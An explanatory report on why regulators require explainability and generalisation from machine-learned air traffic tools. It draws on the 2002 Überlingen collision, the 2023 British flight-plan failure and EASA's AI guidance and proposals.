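# Explainability and generalisation requirements for machine learning in safety-critical air traffic management

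## Air traffic control, machine learning and the two requirements

Air traffic management (ATM) is the set of services that organise air traffic, from planning its flow to giving instructions to aircraft in flight. Air traffic controllers are central to ATM and are licensed to keep aircraft safely apart in a given volume of airspace or at an airport. They have worked with computers for decades, and most of that software follows rules that engineers wrote. Some newer tools use machine learning instead. Engineers collect many recorded examples, and a training procedure fits a mathematical model to them. Before controllers come to depend on such a tool, regulators require that people can understand how it reaches its outputs (explainability) and that it performs well on traffic outside its training data (generalisation).

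### The controller's work

Air traffic control providers divide their airspace into sectors, which are blocks with a floor, a ceiling and side boundaries. NATS (2015), which controls en-route traffic over the United Kingdom, merges sectors at night, when few aircraft are flying, and splits them again in the morning. Two controllers normally share a sector, according to *The Area Controller* in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library. The planner works out solutions and telephones neighbouring sectors, while the executive controller talks to the pilots.

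Controllers' main job is to preserve the separation minimum, the smallest distance that the rules allow between two aircraft. In British en-route airspace it is 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically. Aircraft need only one of the two, so one may cross directly above another if they are 1,000 feet apart. The figures vary with the radar and the kind of airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates and provides air traffic control in the United States, sets its minimums in *Section 5. Radar Separation*. They are 5 miles for most en-route traffic, 3 miles near many airports and up to 8 miles for a small aircraft behind the very largest, whose wake could destabilise it. A predicted breach of the minimum is called a conflict.

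Controllers find conflicts mostly by looking from aircraft to aircraft, usually for a second or two each. According to SKYbrary, they try to leave none unattended for more than a minute. When they find a problem, they plan a remedy (a new level, a turn, a shortcut or a change of speed), give the instruction and resume scanning. They continue like this for an hour or two until their next break.

Controllers can have little time to prevent a loss of separation. Two aircraft at the same level, flying straight at each other at 450 knots each, close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. If they are 30 miles apart when the controller notices, they will cover the 25 miles to a 5-mile separation minimum in 100 seconds and meet 20 seconds later.

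*PASS Final report* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010) analysed 180 European incidents in which an automatic alarm went off on the ground or in a cockpit. En route, the ground alarm, called short-term conflict alert, came on average 26 seconds before the aircraft lost separation. The controller gave a first instruction about 10 seconds after the alarm, and the pilot began to respond about 10 seconds after that. On those averages, the aircraft have six seconds left to turn or climb, in which the head-on pair would close a mile and a half. Controllers did not react to one alarm in seven. The sample leans towards serious incidents because it is drawn from those people reported, and the warning times vary widely, so an ordinary alarm may well leave more time.

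Controllers therefore try to resolve conflicts long before any alarm, with help from conventional software. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* gives the usual look-ahead times as one or two minutes for the conflict alert, five to eight minutes for the executive controller's tactical tool, and up to twenty or thirty minutes for a planning tool.

### Written rules and trained models

Reviewers can check conventional software of this kind line by line. A simple conflict program assumes that both aircraft hold their present course and speed. If p is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v is its relative velocity, the two are closest after a time t = −(p · v) / |v|², when the distance between them is |p + vt|. Suppose the program must warn the controller if this distance is less than 5 miles and t is two minutes or less. A reviewer can point to the line that computes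 t, the line that computes the distance and the line that compares both with the limits. For the head-on pair at 30 miles, t is two minutes and the distance is zero, so the program warns.

The reviewer can also tell from the formula that its results will be misleading when speeds change, because it treats v as constant. SKYbrary cautions against relying on tools that use only radar tracks when aircraft are climbing or descending and their ground speed may change by more than 100 knots.

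Confidence in aviation software depends on this kind of reading. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results. This tracing gives assurance that the program does what it should and contains nothing extra.

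Tracing fails with a trained model. The model too is a function, f(x), that turns inputs x (positions, speeds, aircraft types, winds) into an output such as a predicted rate of climb. But its behaviour depends on numerical parameters, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the outputs are close to the recorded answers. The code that multiplies and adds these numbers may be short, but an inspector learns almost nothing from it, because no parameter represents a rule such as "keep 5 miles". Durand and colleagues, whose own example is a camera system that finds runways, add that different inputs activate different subsets of the parameters, so nobody can follow how a single parameter affects the result. For the same reason, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) judges the existing standards insufficient, since development now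 starts from data instead of requirements.

Ordinary testing also reveals less about a trained model than about conventional software. A tester of the closest-approach program can try a few cases from each branch of the code, because the same lines handle all the cases in between. A trained model's correct answer for one input guarantees little about similar inputs, and Durand and colleagues count large changes in output caused by small changes in input as a major failure mode. Developers therefore test statistically, holding back a set of examples from training, measuring the model's error on them and inferring how well it will perform in service. This inference is sound only to the extent that those examples resemble future traffic.

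### The terms that regulators use

A model that predicts how fast an aircraft will climb can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes it as one of the worked ATM examples in its 2024 guidance. Conflict tools need such predictions to work out whether a departing aircraft will be above or below another when their paths cross.

**Generalisation** is how well a trained model performs on data outside its training set. A climb model trained on last year's departures generalises if it is about as accurate on next week's. EASA uses the word more narrowly, for performance on new data with the same distribution as the training set, which here would mean the same mix of aircraft, routes and weather.

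**Distribution shift** is a change in the mix of cases between training and use. For example, if a neighbouring country closes its airspace, long-haul aircraft heavy with fuel may begin to climb through a sector where the training data contained only short-haul flights. The predicted climb rates may then be too high, even if every input looks ordinary.

**Robustness** is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs are noisy, unusual or slightly altered. One mathematical form of it, which EASA calls stability, requires that if two inputs x and x′ differ by less than a small amount δ, the outputs f(x) and f(x′) differ by less than some ε. For example, a slight radar error in an aircraft's position should not change its predicted climb rate by 1,000 feet a minute.

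The **operational design domain (ODD)** is the declared range and mix of conditions for which engineers designed a machine-learning component. For the climb model, it might list aircraft types, altitudes and air temperatures, with the expected share of each. It should also record where the limits on one parameter depend on the value of another. EASA's guidance calls an input a novelty if it satisfies every declared limit but would fall outside the ODD if the engineers had included one more parameter. If the ODD leaves out take-off weight, the long-haul flights are a novelty, and an automatic check against the declared ranges would pass them all.

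**Explainability** is the capability to give people understandable, reliable, relevant and timely information on how a system produces its results. A good explanation depends on who needs it. Development explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. An investigator may want to know which inputs influenced a prediction, and has days to find out. Operational explainability serves users such as controllers during their work. A controller who receives advice to turn a flight 10 degrees right wants to see at a glance which other aircraft the turn avoids and by how much.

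### Why regulators ask for both

A model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on the next day's flights, so good results on recorded traffic prove little by themselves. Evidence of generalisation addresses this, but only across a population of cases. For example, it might show that the climb prediction is close enough for 99 departures in 100, with statistical bounds on that figure. The controller has to deal with one particular pair of aircraft, and an explanation should help in deciding whether the prediction is close enough in that case.

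Strength in one requirement does not make up for weakness in the other. For example, the climb model might feed a display that shows flight A passing 2,000 feet above flight B and explains that aircraft of A's type climb at 2,500 feet a minute. This explanation is clear and quick to read, but if A is one of the heavy long-haul flights, it is wrong, and its clarity makes the mistake more persuasive. A conflict adviser, on the other hand, might be right almost every time but display only "turn left 20 degrees". A controller with a second or two for each aircraft can then either obey without knowing why or work the problem out again, which means the tool has saved no time.

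Durand and colleagues consider explainability useful for debugging machine learning systems but unnecessary for certifying them, which they think should depend on the performance of the whole system. They also warn that allowing only interpretable models would give up some of the safety that machine learning can offer. Their argument suits their runway detector, because conventional software bounds and monitors its output and nobody has to read that output and act on it in seconds. The argument probably also applies to ATM components that feed other software in the same way. It is much weaker for advice given to a controller, because the performance of the whole system then includes what the controller does with the advice.

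### Where ATM uses machine learning

In *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues describe safety-critical applications as those in which any failure could lead to catastrophic events. Whether an ATM tool is safety-critical depends more on where its output is used than on the technique that produces it.

Much of the activity in 2025 and 2026 concerns planning. *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) reports on a November meeting at EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation. The technology company Indra showed a flight predictor, the Italian provider ENAV a system for reconfiguring airspace, and the manufacturer Leonardo a tool that balances the demand for flights against capacity. An error in planning usually causes delay, because flights wait on the ground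 for congestion that never comes. A forecast that is too low is more harmful, since it can send a sector more aircraft than its controllers can comfortably handle. They can still restrict the traffic as the peak builds, and they have far longer than 100 seconds to do it.

Speech recognition turns radio exchanges into text. At the same meeting, Airbus Protect and the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry demonstrated software that detects readback errors, in which a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly. If the software misses an error, the controller is no worse off than without it, as long as they are still listening. A system that enters the spoken level into the flight's electronic record carries more risk, because if it recognises the level incorrectly, some conflict alerts will use the wrong level in their calculations.

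Arrival-spacing tools, another of EASA's worked examples, calculate how far each landing aircraft should stay behind the one in front. An aircraft that follows too closely can fly into the other's wake close to the ground, but too wide a gap wastes runway time and causes delay.

A bad output can lead most directly to a loss of separation in conflict advice, where software proposes a turn or a flight level to keep two aircraft apart. Some of the most ambitious work on conflict advice is still research. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a program that learned by trial and error to manage en-route traffic in a simulated copy of London's airspace. NATS and its university partners built the simulation with data from more than 20 million flights.

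### What "human-centric" means

EASA calls its approach to all these tools human-centric, meaning that people keep the authority, information and skill to direct the operation. *Assessing the potential of artificial intelligence*, an article from CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers, describes the usual expectation that in most systems the software will propose a solution and the controller will accept or reject it. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, the user remains accountable for the operation, both with tools that only assist and with tools that carry out some actions under the user's oversight. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June also covers applications whose user may be remote or absent.

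It is easier to write a rule that gives people authority than to ensure they have the information and skill to use it. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Operators may trust a system too much or too little, and EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

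Controllers can sometimes check a model's advice without knowing how the model produced it. If software proposes turning an aircraft 15 degrees right, the controller can try that heading in a conventional tactical tool, which SKYbrary says evaluates it almost immediately, and see whether it clears the other aircraft. Controllers cannot check a spacing distance on final approach this way, because they cannot normally see wakes on their screens. If the tool shows 4 miles where the aircraft needed 5, nothing on the display looks wrong. They can refuse the figure, but they have no good basis for doing so, and their confidence in it has to come from the people who tested the model. This raises the question of whether a person can be responsible for advice that they cannot check.

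## Überlingen 2002 and the British flight-plan failure of 2023

Long before machine learning reached their tools, controllers depended on software they could not fully check. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany while technicians had switched off some of the equipment at the responsible control centre. In 2023 a single flight plan stopped automatic flight-plan processing across the United Kingdom. Both failures show the problems that requirements for generalisation and explainability address, although neither involved machine learning.

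### The night of 1 July 2002

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU), reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radar data and interviews. Two controllers were on duty that night for all of Zurich's airspace, which included part of southern Germany. At about 21:15 UTC (23:15 local time), one went to rest in a lounge, as night staff had done for years with management's knowledge. The other controller did the planner's and the executive's work and some of the supervisor's.

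Technicians had just begun about six hours of work to redraw the centre's upper sectors. To do this, they disconnected the workstations from the main radar computer and put them into fallback mode, in which a backup computer with no link to the flight plans supplied the radar picture. This was a degraded mode, in which a system still runs but some of its functions are missing or less reliable. The controller knew about only some of the changes.

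| Change during the work | What the controller knew |
|---|---|
| Visual conflict alert off | He did not realise it was off |
| No automatic matching of radar targets to flight plans | He tried to match one by hand |
| Separation minimum up from 5 to 7 nautical miles | He remembered this |
| Direct telephone lines to other centres off from 21:23 | He agreed to it after first refusing; nobody told him when they worked again at 21:34:37 |
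| Backup telephone system faulty | He found out when his calls failed |

A memorandum of 25 June had announced the fallback mode, but it did not mention the missing visual alert or the telephone shutdown. Neither controller had read the written instructions. The BFU thought this made little difference, since the documents did not explain how the work would affect the equipment. The system manager's spoken briefing also left out the effects of disconnecting the main computer. A technical expert from the centre's management was in the room and could have helped, but nobody had explained his role, and the controller took him for another technician.

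At 21:30 a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board called Zurich from 36,000 feet. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots had just reached the same level, 64 nautical miles away, on a path that crossed the Tupolev's at right angles. The controller did not notice the conflict. He was busy with a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, which he had to handle from a neighbouring workstation with its own radio frequency and map scale. He also tried seven times to telephone the airport on the faulty line.

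Controllers in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, had a working conflict alert, which went off at 21:33:24. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. To preserve separation at a normal rate of descent, the Zurich controller had to give the Tupolev its descent instruction by 21:33:49. He gave it a minute later, 43 seconds before the collision.

Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a cockpit system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues commands to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Just as the controller finished instructing the Tupolev to descend, TCAS issued a command to climb in the Tupolev and to descend in the Boeing. The Tupolev's crew kept descending and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending.

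At 21:35:00 the main computer, still running in the background, sounded a conflict alert through a separate loudspeaker, but nobody in the control room heard it. The controller saw the Tupolev descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus, whose next radio call overlapped with the Boeing crew's report that they were descending too. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32 near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died.

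### The causes

The BFU identified two immediate causes. Controllers did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS command. It also found three underlying organisational failings: international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, Zurich's managers did not ensure that controllers staffed every open workstation through the night, and they had for years tolerated controllers working alone.

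The degraded mode is not on this list. The BFU judged the radar in fallback mode good enough for safe operation and pointed out that controllers must be able to work without a conflict alert. But it also calculated that the visual alert would have appeared on both of the controller's screens about two and a half minutes before the collision and almost two minutes before he acted, giving him ample time. The loss of the alert therefore removed a defence but was not enough to cause the collision by itself, and the second controller and the telephones were unavailable at the same time.

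Two other defences, TCAS and the controller, worked against each other. In EUROCONTROL simulations, the TCAS commands would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main way to avoid collisions, yet prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. Machine-learned conflict advice adds another source of instructions to a control room, so whoever introduces it has to decide in advance which source takes priority.

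### One flight plan, 28 August 2023

Airlines file a flight plan for each flight through controlled airspace, giving the route as a series of coded waypoints and airways. EUROCONTROL converts the plan to a European format, adds further waypoints and sends it to the countries concerned. In Britain, a NATS program called FPRSA-R then finds the part of the route inside UK airspace and passes it on for display at controllers' workstations.

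At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, FPRSA-R received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the next 20 seconds. The program identified where the flight would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because neither was in the airline's original plan. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was in the original plan, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the flight would pass long before it reached Britain. The program accepted the match, which produced a route that left the UK before entering it.

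FPRSA-R treated this impossible result as a critical error, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode so that corrupt data would not reach controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and stopped in the same way. The plan was valid and complied with international rules.

Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800. The controllers' system held four hours of processed data, which grew less accurate as flights changed speed, route or level. From 11:00 NATS and EUROCONTROL limited traffic across UK airspace to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 they had cut the limit to 30.

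NATS's engineers saw both systems in maintenance mode, and restarting them did not help. A separate message switch queued incoming plans and removed each one only after FPRSA-R confirmed processing it. Because FPRSA-R stopped before it could confirm, the switch resent the same plan at every reconnection. At 12:58, almost four and a half hours after the failure, engineers from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told NATS to isolate the plan in the queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

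Much of the delay came from the order in which NATS called for help. The system specialist was on call at home because of the holiday, tried to fix the fault remotely and then needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted its design expert after more than three hours and the manufacturer after more than four. The manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

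The engineers also had too little information. The design expert did not recognise the fault message in the log. Staff did not clearly understand the status of the data in the message switch and lacked clear documentation of how the systems were connected. NATS's *Major Incident Investigation Final Report* (2024) treats the lack of an up-to-date system map as a minor finding, on the grounds that constant changes make such a map effectively impossible to maintain. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel called it a major finding.

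The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The regulator's first announcement, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator to launch independent review of NATS technical failure*, mentioned hundreds of delayed and cancelled flights, but at 150 passengers a flight, 300,000 people would amount to 2,000 cancellations. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result.

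### An input that the software could not handle

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel that they could not reasonably have found this case before the system entered service. The failure required a flight plan with two waypoints that shared a code, one on each side of UK airspace. The airline's original version of the plan also had to include only the earlier of the two and omit the true exit point. None of the more than 15 million plans that FPRSA-R had already processed had this combination.

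Duplicate waypoint codes, however, were a well-known problem. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicates. The manufacturer's programmers missed the necessary logic, and neither company's tests revealed the gap. Further tests by NATS in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 version had contained a different check, which would have sent the plan to staff for manual processing while the software continued processing the other plans. NATS had not known about this check, and the manufacturer left it out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021.

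People had foreseen duplicate waypoints, but the program in use could not handle them. Tracing requirements to code should have revealed that one had not been implemented. Developers can test a trained model only on examples, and a case that did not occur in 15 million flight plans would probably be missing from the test data too.

The long record of success is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a program handles n independent cases from the same mix without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. For 15 million plans, that is one in 5 million. FPRSA-R entered service in 2018, so it handled roughly 3 million plans a year, and a failure every 20 months would be consistent with its record. Also, only the plans since the 2021 rewrite are evidence about the version that failed.

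A backup gives little protection against a bad input if it runs the same program as the primary system. NATS's backup had its own power supply and equipment room because it was mainly meant to cover hardware faults. Two copies of one trained model would likewise give the same wrong answer to the same input.

FPRSA-R detected that its result was impossible. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel thought the software should have set the one plan aside and continued, while NATS argued that it could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. A trained model, by contrast, normally returns an ordinary-looking output even when the input is far from anything in its training data. Stopping the model then requires a separate safeguard, such as a run-time monitor that checks whether inputs and outputs stay within declared limits.

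Updates need as much care as new systems. Retraining a model could remove a useful behaviour that nobody had listed as a requirement, much as the 2021 rewrite removed the check. On 13 November 2026, a network fault grounded flights across the United States. *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (Associated Press, 2026) describes this as the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. Officials blamed "overloaded" systems (Associated Press, *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop*, 2026), but sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

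### Knowing what has been lost

The Zurich controller knew that he was in fallback mode, and the British engineers knew that both of their systems were in maintenance mode, but this was not enough information for them to act on. If the controller had known that the visual alert was off, he could have asked his colleague to stay or checked the upper airspace more often. The BFU held that a missing alert should not change how controllers separate aircraft, but that they may plan more cautiously. The engineers needed to know which plan had caused the error and that it was still in the queue.

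In the terms now used for machine learning, the controller at Überlingen lacked operational explainability, and the NATS engineers lacked development explainability. Development explainability can be urgent too, as it was in the British case, where the engineers had about four hours before the stored flight data ran out.

Alarms and status displays often report a fault but not its consequences. Zurich's workstations marked an unavailable radar mode in red but did not show that the visual conflict alert was also unavailable. Most of the controllers the BFU interviewed did not fully know what they lost in fallback mode, and the centre did not regularly train them to work in that mode. The audible alert announced "conflict, conflict" only once and required no acknowledgement, so a controller who missed it heard the same silence as if there had been no conflict.

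The BFU recommended that workstations show when the conflict alert has failed or is unavailable, and that the audible warning continue until the controller acknowledges it. The duties EASA sets out for informing users of AI systems address a similar need.

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system, or the work it supports, less carefully because it has usually been reliable. It makes a silent conflict alert especially misleading. Silence normally means that the alert has found no conflict, but the alert is also silent when someone has switched it off, so a complacent user has no prompt to look again. A trained model that is almost always right invites the same reliance, and its errors may be as hard to notice as a missing alert.

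The BFU did not attribute the Zurich controller's mistake to complacency, and the Airbus and the telephone trouble explain his inattention at least as well. In its human-factors analysis, however, the BFU noted that people who divide their attention tend to see what they expect. It also warned that on quiet nights a controller may lose track of the traffic because there is too little to do.

Information about a degraded system also has to arrive while people can still use it. The controller had let his colleague leave before either of them knew about the delayed Airbus, and the system manager had assured him that the backup telephone was available. The BFU concluded that by the time he realised the telephone was not working, it was too late to call his colleague back.

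## The European rules: EASA's AI guidance, its 2025 proposal and the AI Act

EASA wants the suppliers of machine-learned tools to declare a tool's limits in advance, monitor them in use and tell the controller what to do when the tool goes outside them. The documents for the night work at Zurich lacked this kind of information, as they did not explain how the work would affect the controller's equipment. EASA has published its demands in three main texts: Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI (March 2024), a regulatory proposal called NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) and a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper (June 2026). As of September 2026, none of them was binding law.

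### Guidance, a proposal and a draft

EASA publishes concept papers so that companies can prepare for future rules. A 2021 paper covered tools that assist people, and Issue 02 adds tools that also carry out some actions themselves. EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as usable but not as definitive guidance, and it limits them to two kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, the training examples include the right answers, such as the recorded climb rate of each past departure. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns in examples that have no answers attached, for example by sorting past flights into groups with similar routes. Issue 02 excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It also excludes models that go on learning in service, so an authority would always be approving a fixed model.

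Guidance can still bind a company in practice. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how EASA uses the concept paper's objectives to write conditions for individual projects, which a company must meet to have its product approved. The three engineers, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. The paper covers equipment on aircraft, but the objectives also apply to control rooms.

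A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a set of draft rules that EASA opens for comment. NPA 2025-07 turns the approach of Issue 02 into draft specifications for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The draft is generic and does not specify which of an air traffic control provider's existing duties will change, which a second proposal is meant to do. The project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations to amend, including those on controller licensing, air traffic providers and ground equipment.

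EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, according to its announcement in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. It had not done so by 10 September, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them.

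In the draft Issue 03, EASA has added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that draw conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules) and systems whose user is remote or absent. The program that learned to manage simulated London traffic by trial and error would fall outside Issue 02 but within this draft. The consultation on the draft ended on 12 August 2026.

Until EASA finishes, providers work under existing law. A 2017 EU regulation requires air traffic control providers to assess the safety of any change to their "functional system" and obtain an authority's approval. The functional system consists of people, procedures and equipment, so the provider has to consider how controllers will use a new tool as well as whether the software works. Two regulations from 2023 cover the certification of ground equipment and the approval of the organisations that design it. A machine-learned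 tool therefore already needs a safety argument, but the existing rules lack an agreed account of what evidence would show that a trained model generalises.

### Who decides and who acts

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. The controller tools in this table are illustrations, and EASA did not assign their levels.

| Level | Division of work | Possible controller tool |
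|---|---|---|
| 1A | Software improves the information; the controller decides and acts | A display of predicted climb rates |
| 1B | Software helps with the choice; the controller decides and acts | An adviser that proposes a turn, which the controller may accept and radio to the pilot |
| 2A | Software carries out tasks assigned to it in advance, under the controller's oversight | A program that sends crews routine changes of radio frequency |
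| 2B | Software and controller share a goal and reassign tasks as they go | A program that takes over some of a busy sector's flights by agreement with the controller |
| 3A | Software decides and acts; a person safeguards it from a distance | A program that separates night traffic and alerts a remote controller if it needs help |
| 3B | Software decides and acts without supervision | The same program with nobody on call |

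There is also a Level 0, for software that analyses information in the background without a direct user or any link to a decision.

The main boundary for controllers is between Levels 1 and 2. At Level 1 they carry out every action themselves, while at Level 2 the software may choose and carry out actions under their full oversight. They can override it at any time. EASA leaves accountability with the user at both levels but accepts that this will need to be reconsidered at Level 3, because the software then has full authority.

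The levels measure a tool's authority, which is a poor guide to its danger. A Level 1 tool that recommends a wrong turn could do much more harm than a Level 2 tool that sends a frequency change a few seconds late. They also describe the formal arrangement, which may differ from what happens in the control room. If a busy controller accepts every proposal because the tool is nearly always right, the tool is in effect making the decisions, but it is still classed as Level 1.

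### Evidence that a model generalises

Nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour back to requirements line by line, so EASA asks for evidence about the data and the training instead. It calls this learning assurance, which covers all the planned steps taken to establish, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness.

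Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and matching tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes the diagram a W.

In outline, the supplier would describe the conditions in which the whole conflict tool will operate and then, in more detail, the ODD of the climb model inside it. The ODD determines which past departures to collect and in what proportions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, objectives DM-07 and DM-08 concern the quality of that data, which here would include the accuracy of the recorded climb rates. The supplier would then choose performance measures, train the model and test it on independent data (LM-02 and LM-05). It must also give quantifiable bounds on generalisation (LM-04), which limit how much worse the model is likely to do on new flights than on the flights used to develop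 it. Finally, it must show that moving the model from the training computers to the operational ones has not degraded its behaviour (LM-06).

LM-04 is the objective that deals most directly with generalisation, and it depends heavily on the ODD. A generalisation bound normally assumes that new flights come from the same mix as the old ones. After a distribution shift, such as the arrival of the heavy long-haul flights, the bound no longer applies, although the number in the safety file stays the same. A supplier who offers a bound without a way to detect such a shift has therefore met only part of the need.

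Issue 02 acknowledges that suppliers may not be able to satisfy every objective. If they cannot open the "black box" far enough, they may have to reduce the remaining risk another way, such as with a conventional program that rejects impossible climb rates. Such a program would catch a prediction of 20,000 feet a minute, but not one of 2,500 for an aircraft that can climb at only 1,500.

### The ceiling on critical uses

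The evidence a tool needs depends on its assurance level, which reflects how serious its failure would be. ATM software has four levels, and level 1 is the strictest. In Issue 02, EASA states that it will initially accept supervised learning only in components at levels 3 and 4. It will accept unsupervised learning only at level 4.

| Technique | Software assurance levels that EASA will initially accept in ATM |
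|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 3 and 4 |
| Unsupervised learning | 4 only |
| Reinforcement learning | Outside the scope of Issue 02 |

EASA's two reasons are that it has little operational experience with its own guidance and that nobody has yet settled how to demonstrate some of the hardest objectives at the strictest levels. Methods for calculating generalisation bounds are even less mature for unsupervised learning.

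Issue 02 also rules out reducing the assurance level for items inside a machine-learning component. In conventional aircraft systems, designers can sometimes justify a lower level for one part because an independent part would also have to fail before anyone was harmed. EASA does not yet allow this argument for the parts of a machine-learning component. The argument requires confidence that the two parts will not fail on the same input, which is hard to establish with a trained model. Durand and colleagues, who rely on conventional software to bound and monitor their runway detector, would probably still find the rule too strict.

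Whether the ceiling keeps machine learning out of conflict advice depends on how a provider assesses the controller's role. If the provider assumes that controllers will notice and reject bad advice, a wrong proposal wastes a little time, and a modest assurance level seems enough. If the provider assumes that controllers will often accept the advice without checking, the same proposal can lead to a loss of separation, and the tool may need an assurance level above the ceiling. Optimism about controllers' vigilance therefore reduces the evidence a supplier must produce about the software, so it is important for authorities to examine that assumption as critically as the model.

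EASA makes a similar distinction for AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output without full, independent verification, but may not need it if the output is verified in this way. A controller who tries a proposed heading in a conventional tactical tool before accepting it comes close to independent verification, at least for the aircraft in that tool's data, but a glance at the proposal is not enough.

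EASA has promised to revisit the ceiling as experience grows. In September 2026 Issue 03 was still a proposal, so the ceiling in Issue 02, the latest finished version, was still the one for suppliers to plan around. The draft may loosen the ban on reductions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes a possible reduction of one assurance level for AI that is shown to make operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic kinds of failure, and it could not take a system below a set minimum.

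There is a good case for such an exception, since a rule based only on the consequences of a tool's failure ignores the accidents the tool might prevent. In ATM, though, the benefit will be hard to prove, because serious losses of separation are so rare that a trial would need a great deal of traffic to show that a tool had reduced them. According to the same post, the draft also lets suppliers gather experience in "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real traffic without directing it. The net effect of a conflict adviser on safety depends both on its accuracy and on whether controllers who have it stop looking for conflicts themselves, and shadow operations would measure only its accuracy.

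### Explanations for four groups

EASA's definition of explainability also requires an appropriate level of detail, which depends on the audience. EASA identifies four groups who need explanations: the people who develop an application, those who approve it, those who use it at work, and those who later analyse what it did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators.

Developers, certifiers and investigators all need to see in detail how inputs affect outputs, where the model performs badly and whether its data are biased, so EASA groups their needs under development explainability. Operational explainability covers only the needs of controllers and pilots.

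EASA's summary of the two kinds of explainability mentions "appropriate timing" only for operational explainability, but NATS's engineers needed an explanation urgently in 2023. A provider that depends on a machine-learned tool should therefore ask how quickly its engineers could diagnose a failure, not only whether they could.

According to EASA, end users need explanations to trust the system, anticipate its behaviour and understand its actions. But extra trust is harmful when the system is wrong, so a better test of an explanation is whether users accept good advice more often and bad advice less often. Trials can measure this by including some bad advice.

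### Telling the controller about limits

EASA expects suppliers to consider failures before they build a system. Issue 02 requires a description of how people will use the system, its operating limits and the division of tasks (objective CO-04). The description should include scenarios with degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected. At Zurich, such a description would have had to cover fallback mode, the missing conflict alert and the telephones.

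In service, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in their mix as well as their individual ranges, and whether its confidence in its outputs stays high enough. The first check can catch an aircraft type that the developers never included, even if the model is confident about it. The second can catch a flight that satisfies every declared limit but leaves the model unsure because its training data contained few similar cases. If the ODD omits take-off weight, neither check is certain to catch the heavy long-haul flights individually, but monitoring the mix may reveal them after enough have passed, for instance through an unusual share of distant destinations.

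EASA asks that users receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on it, and that their training cover how to respond. For the climb model, a warning that only read "low confidence" would help as little as the red marking on the Zurich workstations. A more useful warning would identify the flight whose predicted climb is unreliable and include an instruction to separate it by some other means, for example by keeping it level until it has passed the crossing traffic.

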